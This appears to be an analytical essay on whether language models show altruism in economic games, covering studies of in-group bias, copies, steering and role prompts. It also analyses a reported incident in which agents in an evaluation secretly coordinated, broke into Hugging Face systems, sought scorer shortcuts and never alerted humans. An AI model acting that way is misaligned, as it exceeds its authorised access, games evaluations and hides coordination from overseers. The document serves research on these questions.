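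In one setting, the model's jobs fill a shared computing queue just before a deadline, and a second agent can't make progress unless the model gives up some of its places. In others, the model manages an assistant that has received abusive comments on its code, reads messages from an agent struggling with a mathematical proof, or designs an experiment that might be unpleasant for the model it tests. Cassel and colleagues counted how often the models did something that looked like concern, such as giving up places in the queue, offering comfort or adding a way for the tested model to leave the experiment.

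Opus 4.8 helped 38 percent of the time on average, and the other models 27 to 32 percent. The ranking depended heavily on the kind of help. Grok was the most willing to give up places in the queue but almost never comforted anyone, while Claude was more inclined to comfort than to share. A model gives up almost nothing by offering kind words, so doing so requires hardly any α, whereas giving up computing time can put its own task at risk. The average therefore combines acts that require very different sacrifices. Because a user assigned the task, the user may also bear part of the loss when a model gives up computing time.

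Claude and Gemini showed more concern for models from their own family, and Grok showed less for other copies of Grok. Averaged over the settings, these gaps reached 13 percentage points. To find out whether Claude was responding to the recipient's name or its behaviour, Cassel and colleagues changed the labels in a setting where agents compete for resources. Claude gave resources 51 percent of the time to GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8, but only 15 percent of the time to Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. When the researchers varied the model and the label independently, only the label had a significant effect.

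Claude rated both models at about 75 out of 100 in that setting, so differences in expected ability don't explain this. It may have trusted its own family more, or treated the name as a sign of group membership. Its explanations rarely mentioned identity. In 76 percent of sessions with a partner labelled Claude, it justified sharing by calling it efficient. With other labels, it usually justified keeping the resources by saying it was focusing on its own task.

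Claude's behaviour also varied with the recipient's size and distress, and with the cost of helping:

- As a researcher, Claude voiced more concern about larger test subjects. Across 66 open models, the rank correlation between size and concern was 0.86, and the subject's measured ability added no predictive power.
- When Claude could abandon its own task to help a struggling agent, it kept working if the agent expressed moderate distress or none, but nearly always helped if the distress was high.
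- As a moderator, Claude always stepped into a hostile conversation when this left fewer than three other conversations unreviewed, and did so less often as that number rose towards 200. This result covers the three of six conversations in which cost made a difference.

These patterns are roughly what we would expect from an agent that cares about others. A larger model may be more likely to have experiences that matter, and a distressed agent may gain more from help. But the moderator's choice doesn't measure α, because any loss falls on other conversations and Claude gives up nothing itself. The distress result could also come from a learned habit of responding to emotional language. Cassel and colleagues say they can't show what caused the behaviour, and they suggest ordinary helpfulness and a general aversion to signs of distress as alternative explanations.

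The other agent's role also affects how a model treats it. Claude, Gemini and GPT comforted a subordinate 43 percent of the time but supported an equal only 14 percent. An experimenter who calls the recipient "your assistant" may therefore measure a sense of responsibility that would disappear if the prompt said "another agent". A test of general altruism should keep the recipient's identity neutral or vary it systematically.

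### When the partner is a copy

Copies raise a further problem, because a player with no concern for its partner may have a reason to cooperate even in a single round. Two copies of a model with the same prompt will tend to make the same choice. Suppose they match with probability p in a prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. If a player treats its own choice as evidence of its partner's, it expects 3p points from cooperating. From defecting, it expects 1 point if the partner also defects and 5 if the partner cooperates, or p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p. Cooperating is better when

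3p > 5 − 4p, so p > 5/7

| Chance of matching | Expected points from cooperating | Expected points from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5/7 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |

This calculation follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action with the best expected outcome when the choice itself is treated as evidence about what will happen. A player with α = 0.2 needs a p of only 0.625, so more altruism can make up for less similarity, and vice versa.

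In the public goods game, the two are interchangeable. If each of the other players matches with probability p, a selfish player who reasons this way contributes when

2p − 1 > (1 − m) / (m(n − 1))

The right-hand side is the threshold for α from the start of this section. A selfish player who expects a match 75 percent of the time therefore makes the same choice as a player with α = 0.5 who ignores similarity, whatever the group size or return, so an experimenter cannot distinguish them by varying either.

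A causal decision theorist would reject the calculation because the player can't influence the copy's choice, and defecting earns more whatever the copy does. A high p means that both players will probably do the same thing, but on this view neither can make the other cooperate. Defenders of evidential reasoning reply that exact copies will hardly ever choose differently, so the real choice is between 3 points each and 1 point each. Philosophers have not settled this dispute, and an experimenter can't assume that a model takes either side.

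In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to similarity in single-round games. They told each of nine models how similar it was to the other player, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10, and asked for ten decisions at every level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time in the prisoner's dilemma.

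Six of the nine models went from always defecting at a score of 0 percent to always cooperating by a score between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, often reasoning that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80 percent but never at higher scores, and GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout.

The models' written reasoning gives little support for an altruistic explanation. The models regularly cited their own payoffs, and at high scores they often argued that similar players would reach the same decision. Concern for the players' combined welfare was mostly absent. Judged by its choices alone, a model that moved from no cooperation to full cooperation as its partner became more similar would look as if it cared more about players like itself.

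The point at which these models switched can't be compared directly with 5/7, because a similarity score isn't necessarily the chance of a match. Some models treated a dissimilar partner as certain to defect, whatever the model itself chose. Suppose the partner makes the same choice with probability s and otherwise defects. At the standard payoffs, cooperating then earns 3s points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 1/3. Kundu and colleagues' own model resembles this interpretation. With their payoffs, it predicts cooperation at any similarity above 1/2 in both the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. In practice, the models cooperated much less readily with more than one other player.

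Many models also responded to uninformative scores. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku cooperated more at high scores even when told that the scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. A label such as "another instance of you" may therefore work partly as a cue to be friendly, without the model calculating whether the other player will make the same choice.

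Training can change how a model reasons about copies, too. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes training Kimi K2.6 on games against copies of itself. Each answer's score depended on how it would do against the other answers in its batch, and the training reinforced answers that scored above the batch average. Defecting always scored at least as well as the average, so the training favoured it, even though the copies would all have scored higher by cooperating. Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory, including in abstract discussion. So a model that stops cooperating with copies after such training may still care about them as much as it did before.

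An experimenter can test altruism towards a copy with a one-way gift. The recipient makes no choice, so the giver can't treat its own generosity as evidence that the recipient will be generous in return. The prompt should also say that the copy won't be a giver in another game, since the model might otherwise expect a similar gift from it. A model might still give because it counts the copy's points as its own. Comparing how much it gives to a copy and to an unrelated model would show whether it favours copies, but not whether it sees them as others to care about or as part of itself.

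## Does a model's choice in these games show a preference at all?

Giving points away is a sacrifice only if the points matter to the giver. A person who gives up 3 dollars has 3 dollars less to spend, but a language model can't spend the points in a prompt, so it may lose nothing by giving them away. This problem applies equally to repeated games, because explaining cooperation as strategic also assumes that the player wants the points.

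Put in terms of the utility function, α compares two values: w, what a point for the other player is worth to the giver, and v, what a point of its own is worth. If the recipient gains k points for each point given up, giving is worthwhile when

w × k > v

Choices therefore reveal only the ratio α = w/v. If v is zero and w is slightly positive, the player gives everything away at any price and looks extremely altruistic. If both are zero, the formula predicts nothing, and the choice depends on the wording of the prompt or a pattern from the training text. Generosity at a single price is compatible with any of these cases. But a player who gives less as giving becomes more expensive is at least behaving as if v were above zero.

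### Paying a model in tokens

In 2023, Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich tried to give OpenAI's early language models a stake in their choices. The payoffs were tokens, the units OpenAI uses to bill for its models, and the researchers paid for them. They began with a non-social control in which a model chose its own payoff from a range and its choice affected nobody else. If a model doesn't choose the largest amount, it either doesn't prefer more tokens or doesn't understand the question, so its later gifts can't count as sacrifices.

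Only the most advanced model usually chose the largest amount. It was also the most generous in the dictator games that followed, where it shared at rates similar to people's. It gave much less to the human experimenter or an anonymous charity than to another AI agent.

The control makes it unlikely that this model was choosing amounts at random. It doesn't show that the model wanted the tokens, because the largest number is also a likely continuation of a question about payoffs. A model with no memory between sessions also couldn't look forward to using tokens bought on its behalf.

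*The machine psychology of cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2025) describes a later experiment in which Johnson and Obradovich had GPT-3.5 play a trust game with a human experimenter, once for hypothetical stakes and once for real ones. The human paid with his own money, and the model's "payment" was a donation to OpenAI, which the model encountered only as text in the prompt. GPT-3.5 was more trusting when the stakes were hypothetical. The result shows that mentioning real money can change a model's answer, perhaps because people write more cautiously about real money, but it doesn't show that the model valued the payment.

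These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, Johnson and Obradovich described the dictator results as consistent with self-interest and altruism. The journal version has a more cautious title, *Testing for completions that simulate altruism in early language models* (2025). Newer tests replace payment with a loss within the model's own task, or examine the model's internals to find what produces its gifts.

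### When helping uses up the agent's turns

An agent with a task to finish has a use for its remaining turns, even if it has no use for points. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) varies the number of turns an agent has for each task. The agent can also do favours for a second agent, but these take turns it could use for its own work.

| Turns per task | Explicit instruction to help | Favour rate |
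|---|---|---|
| 15 | No | 86% |
| 8 | No | 43% |
| 4 | No | 0% |
| 4 | Yes | 87% |

The agents behaved as if turns had value, since they stopped helping when turns became scarce. Similarly, when Claude was a moderator, it stepped into hostile conversations less often if doing so left more of the other conversations unreviewed. The agents behind the zero in the third row could have helped, because agents with the same four turns helped readily when the prompt told them to.

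The decline still has two possible explanations. The agents may have weighed the favour against the risk to their own task and decided against it. Or, with only four turns, they may have gone straight to their own task without considering what the other agent needed. The instruction may have worked by drawing their attention to that need, since 93 percent of the favours in the last row were volunteered and only 7 percent of tasks included a direct request. An experimenter could distinguish between the explanations by describing the other agent's need in every version and stating how many turns a favour would take.

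The instruction also raised the favour rate by as much as cutting the turns from 15 to 4 had lowered it. A developer who knew only how these agents responded to scarcity would badly mispredict their behaviour once this one-sentence instruction was added.

The turns have value because of the task someone assigned. In such a test, v is the importance of the assigned goal, and α is the weight the agent gives another agent's goal relative to its own. This α is narrower than concern for others at a loss to oneself, but it is the measure that matters to a user whose agent works alongside other people's agents. Calculating α would require a common unit for the value of a turn to one agent and the value of a favour to the other.

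When helping doesn't change a player's own payoff, a player with any positive α will help, and a purely selfish player is indifferent. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tests this case with eight models. Each agent needs information that other agents hold, and sending information doesn't affect the sender's payoff. Some models withheld information that others requested, even though the prompt told the agents to maximise the group's revenue, so even an agent that only follows instructions should have sent it.

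Selfishness can't explain this, because withholding brought the sender no benefit. The paper suggests that these models behave as if they were competing, which in the formula would mean a negative w. They may instead have misunderstood the task. Either way, if a model doesn't help when helping would lower its own payoff, that doesn't establish that the loss was the reason. The test also needs a version in which helping leaves the model's payoff unchanged.

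### Comparing choices with self-descriptions

If a model had a preference for helping others, we might expect its description of itself to match its choices. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared three measures of altruism across 24 models from nine providers.

Andric adapted the first measure from the implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair ideas. Language models have no comparable reaction times, so Andric had them sort 32 words, such as "generous" and "greedy", into "self-interest" and "other-interest". A model scored 1 if it assigned every positive word to other-interest and every negative word to self-interest, and −1 if it did the opposite. The second measure used 17 scenarios, each with one option that favoured the self and one that favoured others. For the third, models rated themselves from 1 to 7 on 15 statements about altruism,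 and Andric converted the ratings to percentages.

| Measure | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting (−1 to 1) | 0.87 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Choices that favoured others | 65.6% | 47.9% | 85.4% |
| Self-rating | 77.5% | 45.2% | 92.2% |

The measures agreed only weakly. The correlation between word sorting and choices was 0.22 (95 percent confidence interval −0.19 to 0.57), and the correlation between self-ratings and choices was 0.36 (−0.04 to 0.66). With only 24 models, these results are compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong one, and Andric warns against concluding that the measures are unrelated. A pilot study with eight models had found a correlation of −0.63 between word sorting and choices.

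The word-sorting scores add little evidence about preferences. "Generous" and "selfless" describe concern for others by definition, so a high score mainly shows that a model knows what the words mean. Andric acknowledges that the test measures explicit associations between words, not unconscious attitudes.

Andric's main finding is that models overestimate their altruism by 12 percentage points on average. Grok 4 Fast, for example, rated itself at 89 percent but favoured others in 56 percent of its choices, while GPT-4o's figures were 73 and 71 percent. However, a self-rating of 77.5 percent is a position on a scale of agreement, not a prediction that the model will favour others in 77.5 percent of these scenarios. The size of the gap depends on how demanding the scenarios are. A fairer test would ask each model to predict its own choices in the same scenarios, as Andric recommends for future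 evaluations.

To discourage evasive answers, Andric asked the models to advise a friend, so any loss would fall on the friend rather than the model. In one scenario, the choice is between waiting for help and swimming out to a drowning stranger. Advice to wait counts as selfish, although it may be sound safety advice.

Andric removed the middle option because every model in the pilot study chose it every time. Offering a balanced answer can therefore hide differences between models that a forced choice reveals. But neither a forced choice nor a model's favourable description of itself means that the model actually loses anything by its choice.

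### Changing features inside a model

Researchers can also look inside a model for a common cause of its generous choices, as Zhang and colleagues did with Llama-3.1-8B. Before producing a word, a language model converts the prompt into long lists of numbers, one layer at a time. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each list as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Many of these features correspond to recognisable ideas.

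They ran the dictator game with two prompts that differed only in describing the model as "generous" or "selfish". The model gave 49.1 percent under the first and 22.1 percent under the second, compared with 46.4 percent when the prompt used neither word. They then identified the features that best accounted for the difference in the model's internal activity. To avoid features tied to one wording, they repeated this with eight more pairs of prompts and kept only features that differed in the same direction in all nine pairs. From these they selected the 2,048 strongest, or 0.024 percent of all the features.

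Such features might accompany generous choices without causing them. To check, Zhang and colleagues ran the "generous" prompt but replaced the values of some features with their values under the "selfish" prompt. Replacing 328 features that are relatively active in multi-step reasoning tasks reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the difference in giving between the two prompts. Replacing 327 features associated with quicker judgements, such as whether a film review is positive, reduced giving by only 1 point. Replacing a random set of the remaining features had even less effect.

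They also combined the differences into a single direction and pushed the model's internal activity along it under a neutral prompt. This technique, called steering, also changed the model's choices in games that had not been used to find the features. In the trust game, the model invested 16.4 percent without steering, 43.2 percent when steered in the generous direction and 2.8 percent when steered in the selfish one. Contributions in the public goods game and offers in the ultimatum game also moved in the expected directions. Answers to three short number puzzles hardly changed, so steering wasn't just raising or lowering every number the model produced.

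This is good evidence that the model's choices in different games partly share a cause, and that its gifts are not separate responses to the wording of each game. But the shared cause looks more like a norm of equal division than like α. Three of the results point in this direction:

- Pushing the model in the generous direction moved its gifts towards an even split. A dictator with a growing α should eventually give everything.
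- As a responder in the ultimatum game, the model demanded higher offers when pushed in the generous direction. A player with any positive α should accept every offer, because a rejection leaves both players with nothing. Rejecting a low offer makes sense for someone who wants to enforce fairness.
- Steering increased gifts even when the recipient received only 25 cents for each dollar given up, and the results were similar at 10 cents. Giving at the lower rate requires an α above 10. A very strong dislike of being ahead could justify it (b above about 0.91), and so could a habit of naming half of the sum.

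The number puzzles don't rule out that habit, since none of them asks the model to divide a sum. Zhang and colleagues found that the fairness features make words such as "split" and "equal" more likely, while the self-interest features do the same for words such as "zero" and "minimal". This gives some reason to suspect the habit, because some of these features may be close to the final answer and have little to do with how the model represents another person's interests.

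The method also begins by instructing the model to be generous or selfish, so it finds what the model uses to follow that instruction. Zhang and colleagues caution that the features may capture only part of what produces generous choices. They studied one small model, and larger models trained to reason at length may work differently.

### Which character is playing?

Phelps and Russell assigned GPT-3.5 fifteen roles. Altruistic roles included a "selfless philanthropist", and competitive ones a "ruthless equities trader". The control prompts described a helpful assistant or a participant in a psychology experiment, or assigned no role. They also varied the capitalization, the names of the options and their order to prevent incidental wording from determining the results. Each role played a single dictator game and a six-round prisoner's dilemma against programs with fixed strategies.

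| Roles | Dictator game: average share given | Prisoner's dilemma: average cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 44% | 67% |
| Cooperative | 38% | 62% |
| Control | 18% | 56% |
| Selfish | 5% | 41% |
| Competitive | 3% | 34% |

The same model gave away almost nothing or nearly half depending on one sentence assigning it a role. This happened even though the dictator prompt told every player that "the object is to earn money for yourself". That instruction may have reduced the control group's gifts, but it can't explain the differences between roles, because it was the same for all of them.

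Even in altruistic roles, the model seldom gave more than half. At least half of its gifts in these roles were exactly 50 percent, although one might expect a selfless philanthropist to give everything. This fits the steering results for Llama. Both models may have learned from human writing that a generous person splits the money equally in this kind of game.

The roles also differed less in the repeated game. Altruistic characters gave about nine times as much as selfish ones in the dictator game but cooperated only 1.6 times as often in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The two games have different payoffs, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable, but a smaller difference makes sense if selfish characters also had reasons to cooperate.

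Phelps and Russell distinguish the model from the character that a prompt creates. They suggest that a model may have no motives of its own, while the character has motives for as long as the conversation lasts. On this view, GPT-3.5 has no single α. Even the "helpful assistant" is a character that developers set up, often with instructions the user doesn't see.

But a model that can play a selfish character may still have a stable default, just as an actor who plays a miser may be generous at home. Defaults also seem to differ between models. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), agents in a simulated society choose moves that can benefit or harm themselves and the society as a whole. The models divided into egoistic and altruistic types, and this division persisted across all the prompt variations. The paper concludes that the tendencies belong to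 the models themselves. However, its evidence of stability comes from one simulated society, so it is weaker evidence of how the same models would behave in a different game.

A default can also change when a developer updates the model. Phelps and Russell tested the same altruistic characters in three versions of GPT-3.5. In the last version, the characters cooperated at least 75 percent of the time whatever their partner did, but in the two earlier versions they cooperated less with partners who defected.

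### When the model recognises the test

A model may also respond to the fact that it is in an experiment. The prompt printed in Phelps and Russell's 2024 preprint, *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, begins by describing "a study of investment choices", and one of the control prompts also states directly that the model is taking part in a psychology experiment. The main results combine all three control prompts, so they don't isolate the effect of that statement on giving.

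Recognizing the game could push a model's choices in either direction. A model that identifies a prisoner's dilemma may defect because that is the textbook answer. One that identifies a dictator game may give the amount it has read that people give, or the amount most likely to earn approval. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in Polachek and colleagues' ultimatum game, for instance, referred to the results of real experiments. Such choices would not be a good guide to what the model does with a shared budget at work.

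Renaming the moves does little to disguise a standard game, since the model may still recognise the payoffs. A better check is to put the same payoffs into an ordinary task, such as dividing computing time between two jobs, and compare the results with those from the standard game. If the model gives less in the ordinary task, it may have recognised the standard game, or the new story may have led it to apply a different norm. Using several unrelated stories would help distinguish these explanations. The experimenter can also ask the model, in separate copies of each conversation, whether the situation looks like a test, then see whether giving is higher in the stories it more often identifies as tests.

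### Is a stable disposition enough?

The original objection can be answered without assuming that a model wants anything. Economists can use utility functions to summarise and predict people's choices without settling what those people feel. Andreoni and Miller's students counted as having stable preferences because their choices were consistent as prices changed. Johnson and Obradovich took a similar view of their trust game, writing that they were "concerned with trust-like behavior", whether or not the model had any concept of trust. If a model reliably gives more when it would lose few points and the recipient would gain more, a developer can predict how it will treat other agents without knowing whether the points matter to it.

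This is a reasonable standard for deciding how to use a model, but it is weaker than the definition of altruism, which requires giving for the other party's sake. The cause of a gift still matters under this standard, because it affects what the model will do in new situations. A habit of halving, a wish for equal payoffs and an α of 1 can all produce an even split at one price, but they lead to different gifts when the price changes, so a developer who has seen only the even split doesn't know which gift to expect.

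The evidence only partly meets the standard. Agents in *The Helpful Agent Problem* responded clearly to the number of turns that helping took, but the experiment varied nothing else. A disposition that resembles concern for others should also respond to how much the recipient gains. Llama's shared features and the persistent types in the simulated society suggest that some tendencies extend beyond a single prompt. But small changes in wording can alter how much a model gives, and Li and Shirado found that longer reasoning can also change how much GPT-4o gives.

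A developer can therefore make useful predictions about a particular model under conditions close to those of the test, with the same system prompt, the same amount of reasoning and similar costs. None of these experiments supports expecting a single value of α to hold for a model under other conditions.

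## What can either design say about agents that gave up their own scores for others?

In July 2026, some AI agents gave up their chances in an evaluation to get information for other agents. OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills and meant them to work separately, but they found a way to exchange messages and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the evidence about their motives comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

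### What the agents gave up

Each agent had its own task and its own score. Many of the tasks were impossible, so the agents looked for other ways to get a passing score and shared what they learned on an improvised message board. Some experiments could help everyone on the board but put the experimenter's own score at risk. METR describes several cases:

- Some agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they had submitted their work and stopped running. A malfunction could have made them fail, and they would never see the result. One agent's reasoning described this as altruistic.
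- One agent agreed to try something that might crash it permanently. Its record ends right after the attempt.
- An agent with a large computing budget left hesitated to end its run early for an experiment. Others urged it to go ahead, and it agreed after reasoning that its own prospects might already be near zero.
- An agent called KAM1196A promised to run an experiment that would probably make it fail, then tried to delay. Another agent told it that it had no score left to lose and that the result would "save hundreds". KAM1196A seems to have agreed, but METR did not confirm that it went ahead.
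- An agent called 49903 declined. It had proposed the idea in the first case, but it removed its own version minutes before submitting. It put the risk to its task at more than 10 percent, and perhaps more than 20, and thought the experiment would add little.

These cases don't show how common sacrifice was. METR used AI agents to search the records and warns that these searchers often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, so their summaries may be too charitable.

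Most cooperation on the board also had more ordinary motives. METR's AI tools labelled the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the break-in during its busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted access to the scorer or information about it, while 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the group or reciprocity. An agent could have several labels, and METR did not check the labels in detail.

### How much did they have to lose?

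Many agents already had little chance of passing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Many agents had also seen their answer through a shortcut and called themselves "poisoned" because they believed the scorer would disqualify them for it. Recruiters on the board looked for agents with little budget left, which also had less to lose.

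A simple calculation, with α applied to chances of passing instead of points, shows why this matters. Suppose an agent has a chance p of passing and gives it up, and the information raises the chances of N other agents by b each. The sacrifice is worthwhile for the agent if

α × N × b ≥ p

If the experiment helps 300 agents by 1 percentage point each, the total gain is three expected passes:

| Agent's own chance of passing | α needed to give it up |
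|---|---|
| 50% | 0.17 |
| 5% | 0.02 |
| 0% | Any α above 0 |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that an agent that believes it has already failed would volunteer even if it cared only slightly about others. A completely selfish agent in that position would be indifferent to volunteering, so having nothing to lose explains why the sacrifice was easy but not why the agent made it.

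The refusal by 49903 is also hard to interpret. If the others stood to gain the same amount, an α of only about 0.07 would justify a 20-point loss in its own chance of passing. But 49903 thought the board already had strong evidence, so it may have expected the others to gain much less. Its refusal is evidence against an automatic habit of sacrifice but doesn't show that its α was zero.

The agents were also wrong about the scoring. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so a "poisoned" agent could have passed by submitting the answer it had. Under the real rules, such an agent gave up a near-certain pass, but it thought it was giving up almost nothing. Calculating α from the real payoffs would therefore greatly overstate its concern for others.

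### Six explanations

Agents may have given up their own scores because they cared about other agents. METR writes that the reasoning of agents in these experiments often reflected "substantial peer altruism", though the reasoning they wrote may not be what caused their choices. Critics of this explanation ask why the concern did not extend to the people running the evaluation. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. But an agent could care about other agents and not about people, just as Claude's willingness to share resources in Cassel and colleagues' experiment depended on how the recipient was labeled.

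Some commentators suspect that OpenAI trained agents in groups and rewarded each agent for the group's results. If five agents each received the group's total number of correct answers as their reward, an agent that gave up its own correct answer so that two others could succeed would raise everyone's reward by 1, including its own. Training would then favour the choices of a player with α = 1, and agents might keep making those choices in an evaluation where they no longer share scores.

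OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* confirms that the company trains its models to communicate through a collaboration tool. The report also found that agents sometimes improvised other ways to collaborate during training, and that training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI believes the behaviour grew out of training with the tool. None of this shows that the agents shared a reward, so that remains speculation.

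Supporters also point out that other companies' agents don't always cooperate so readily. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), most of the Claude models tested either coordinated poorly on a shared software project or largely avoided working on the same files. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all defected at the same time. This is weak evidence about OpenAI's training because the tasks and prompts differed as well as the models. A prisoner's dilemma also rewards defection, whereas in OpenAI's evaluation one agent passing didn't keep another from passing.

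Agents may have treated messages on the board as orders. METR reports one researcher's suggestion that training to collaborate could explain this, and OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the causes of the incident. An agent trained to carry out part of a larger job doesn't need to know how its part helps, and it can learn to do what a coordinating agent asks without weighing its own score against anyone else's.

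**Advance commitment.** Another argument, made in online discussion of the incident, is that a selfish agent could have good reason to commit itself to sacrifice before knowing whether it would be chosen. Suppose 301 agents draw lots, the loser gives up a 50 percent chance of passing, and the other 300 each gain 1 percentage point. Before the draw, each agent's average gain is

(300 × 0.01 − 0.5) / 301 ≈ 0.008

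or about 0.8 percentage points. All 301 should therefore agree to the draw, even with an α of zero. In general, the commitment pays if N × b is greater than p, which is also the condition for a player with α = 1 to make the sacrifice without any commitment. A selfish agent that keeps such a commitment therefore acts as if it cared about the others as much as about itself.

Critics replied that the agents had no way to bind themselves, so a selfish agent should agree to the plan and back out if chosen. They also argued that many common forms of reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward, lead an agent towards whatever serves it best given what the others do. For a chosen agent, that means backing out. The argument's author accepted that these points weakened the argument, no longer regarded the sacrifices as a straightforward prediction, and called them somewhat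 mysterious. The objection does not affect the shared-reward explanation, because an agent rewarded for the group's results earns more by making a useful sacrifice.

Others attribute the sacrifices mainly to the agents' belief that they would fail anyway. This explanation fits the agents that thought they were "poisoned", but it doesn't explain why an agent with a real chance of passing would risk failing.

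In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, suggests that training models to be agreeable may make them give in when other agents press them repeatedly. He also proposes shared rewards and the many examples of self-sacrifice in human writing as possible causes, and stresses that all three are hypotheses. KAM1196A's delay and eventual agreement fit the first hypothesis well, but the agents that volunteered before anyone recruited them do not.

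Most of the agents were also copies of one model, so some may have cooperated because they expected copies to choose as they did.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose an agent with a good chance of completing its task can give up some of that chance so that other agents gain. In the single-round test, nobody asks it to do this, and the others can never return the favour. In the repeated game, the agents can exchange messages and help each other over several rounds, and they know which round is last. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one at work. The last two columns show what happens to the sacrifices when the experimenter removes the recruiters or the benefit to others:

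| Explanation | Single round, no return | Repeated game | No recruiters | No benefit to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for peers | Gives if others gain enough | Still gives in the last round | Continue | Stop |
| Shared-reward habit | Gives if others gain more than it loses | Still gives in the last round | Continue | Stop |
| Following instructions | Keeps its chance | Gives whenever told to | Stop | Continue if told |
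| Advance commitment | Gives only if it could have been a recipient | Gives in the last round if the policy pays on average | Continue | Stop |
| Nothing left to lose | Keeps its chance | Gives only after its own chance has gone | Need another motive | Need another motive |
| Agreement under pressure | Keeps its chance | Gives more after repeated requests | Stop | Continue if pressed |

A habit learned from shared rewards could also be cruder than the table suggests. An agent that had learned to help anyone who looked like a teammate might keep giving up its own score even when the others gained nothing.

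### What a single round could separate

A single-round test could separate several of these explanations because the experimenter can control what the agent stands to lose. If an agent gives up a good chance of passing, it isn't acting only because it has nothing to lose. The experimenter should state the scoring rules and ask the agent, in a separate copy of the conversation, how likely it thinks it is to pass, because otherwise the agent may have a false belief like the one in the incident.

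The experimenter can vary the request and the benefit independently. If the agent gives when told to, even though nobody gains, it is following instructions. If it gives without a request and gives more when others gain more, instructions and pressure can't explain that. Testing for advance commitment requires comparing a version in which the experimenter assigns roles by lot with one in which the agent knows it could never have been a recipient. An agent that gives only in the first version behaves as the commitment argument predicts.

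A single round can't distinguish concern for peers from a habit learned through shared rewards if both lead the agent to give under the same conditions. Researchers would need to compare otherwise similar models trained with and without shared rewards. Even then, both explanations could be true, because a disposition learned in training may still be concern for others. The same applies to habits learned in repeated games.

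### What repeated play could separate

Repeated play is better for studying pressure. An experimenter can record whether an agent agrees after the first request or only after the fifth, and whether it keeps a promise once it sees what it would lose. KAM1196A's record suggests this kind of sequence, but nobody varied the number of requests while keeping the agent's prospects the same. The experimenter can also lower the agent's chance of passing from round to round and see when it starts to volunteer. An agent that volunteers only when that chance reaches zero fits the nothing-left-to-lose explanation.

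As in other repeated games, help in earlier rounds may be strategic. OpenAI quotes an agent that reasoned that helping a peer would not benefit its own task, but that the group might then find a more general solution. The sacrifices were more like decisions in a last round, because an agent that had stopped running could not use what the others learned.

Giving in the last round could still be reciprocity, though. The agents had been using each other's discoveries, and KAM1196A's reasoning mentioned fairness. In a repeated game, it is therefore hard to tell whether an agent cares about its peers, is repaying them, or is keeping a commitment. A single-round test in which an agent can give to others that have never helped it would remove repayment as a motive.

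In the incident, the first agents to send back information about the scoring volunteered soon after 49903 proposed the idea, before anyone was assigned to recruit them. These experiments then largely stopped until a coordinating agent appointed recruiters. Recruiting seems to have mattered, but it can't explain every sacrifice. The comparison between periods with and without recruiters is rough, because the first volunteers had read the proposal and later experiments sought different information.

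Researchers can't easily run these tests on the model behind most of the sacrifices, because OpenAI has deactivated it and restricted research access. GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5 percent of the agents involved, remains in public use. If it kept its own score in a controlled test, that would not show what the deactivated model would have done.

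## How can the two designs be combined in one study?

A researcher can combine the two designs by giving a model the same choice under different conditions. In the study described here, the model can either give up 4 points to create 12 or keep what it has. The researcher varies whether anyone gets the 12 points, whether the recipient can send some back, and whether more rounds follow. Since the amounts stay the same, differences in how often the model gives must come from these three features or from chance.

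### Six versions of one gift

The prompt sets no goal, and the model and the recipient each start every round with 20 points. A gift leaves the model with 16 points and the recipient with 32, so a wish for equality can't explain it. A yes-or-no choice also removes the option of an even split, which attracts both people and models. According to *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019), a meta-analysis of 616 dictator experiments found that people typically give either nothing or half.

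In the non-social control, the program deletes the 12 points. In the other versions, the points go to another agent, which either cannot respond or can send points back. Each version is played both as a single round and as a repeated game with an 80 percent chance of another round (δ = 0.8). At this stage, the researcher counts only the first decision in each repeated game, because later decisions also depend on what the recipient has done.

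The percentages below are invented to illustrate the calculation. They show how often a model might give:

| Who gets the 12 points? | One round | More rounds likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15% | 15% |
| An agent that can't send anything back | 35% | 40% |
| An agent that can send points back | 50% | 75% |

The 75 percent in the last cell then breaks down into four parts:

| Comparison | Percentage points | Likely source |
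|---|---|---|
| Nobody benefits, one round | 15 | Default tendency to give, including mistakes |
| Add a recipient (35 − 15) | 20 | Concern for the recipient, or a norm of sharing |
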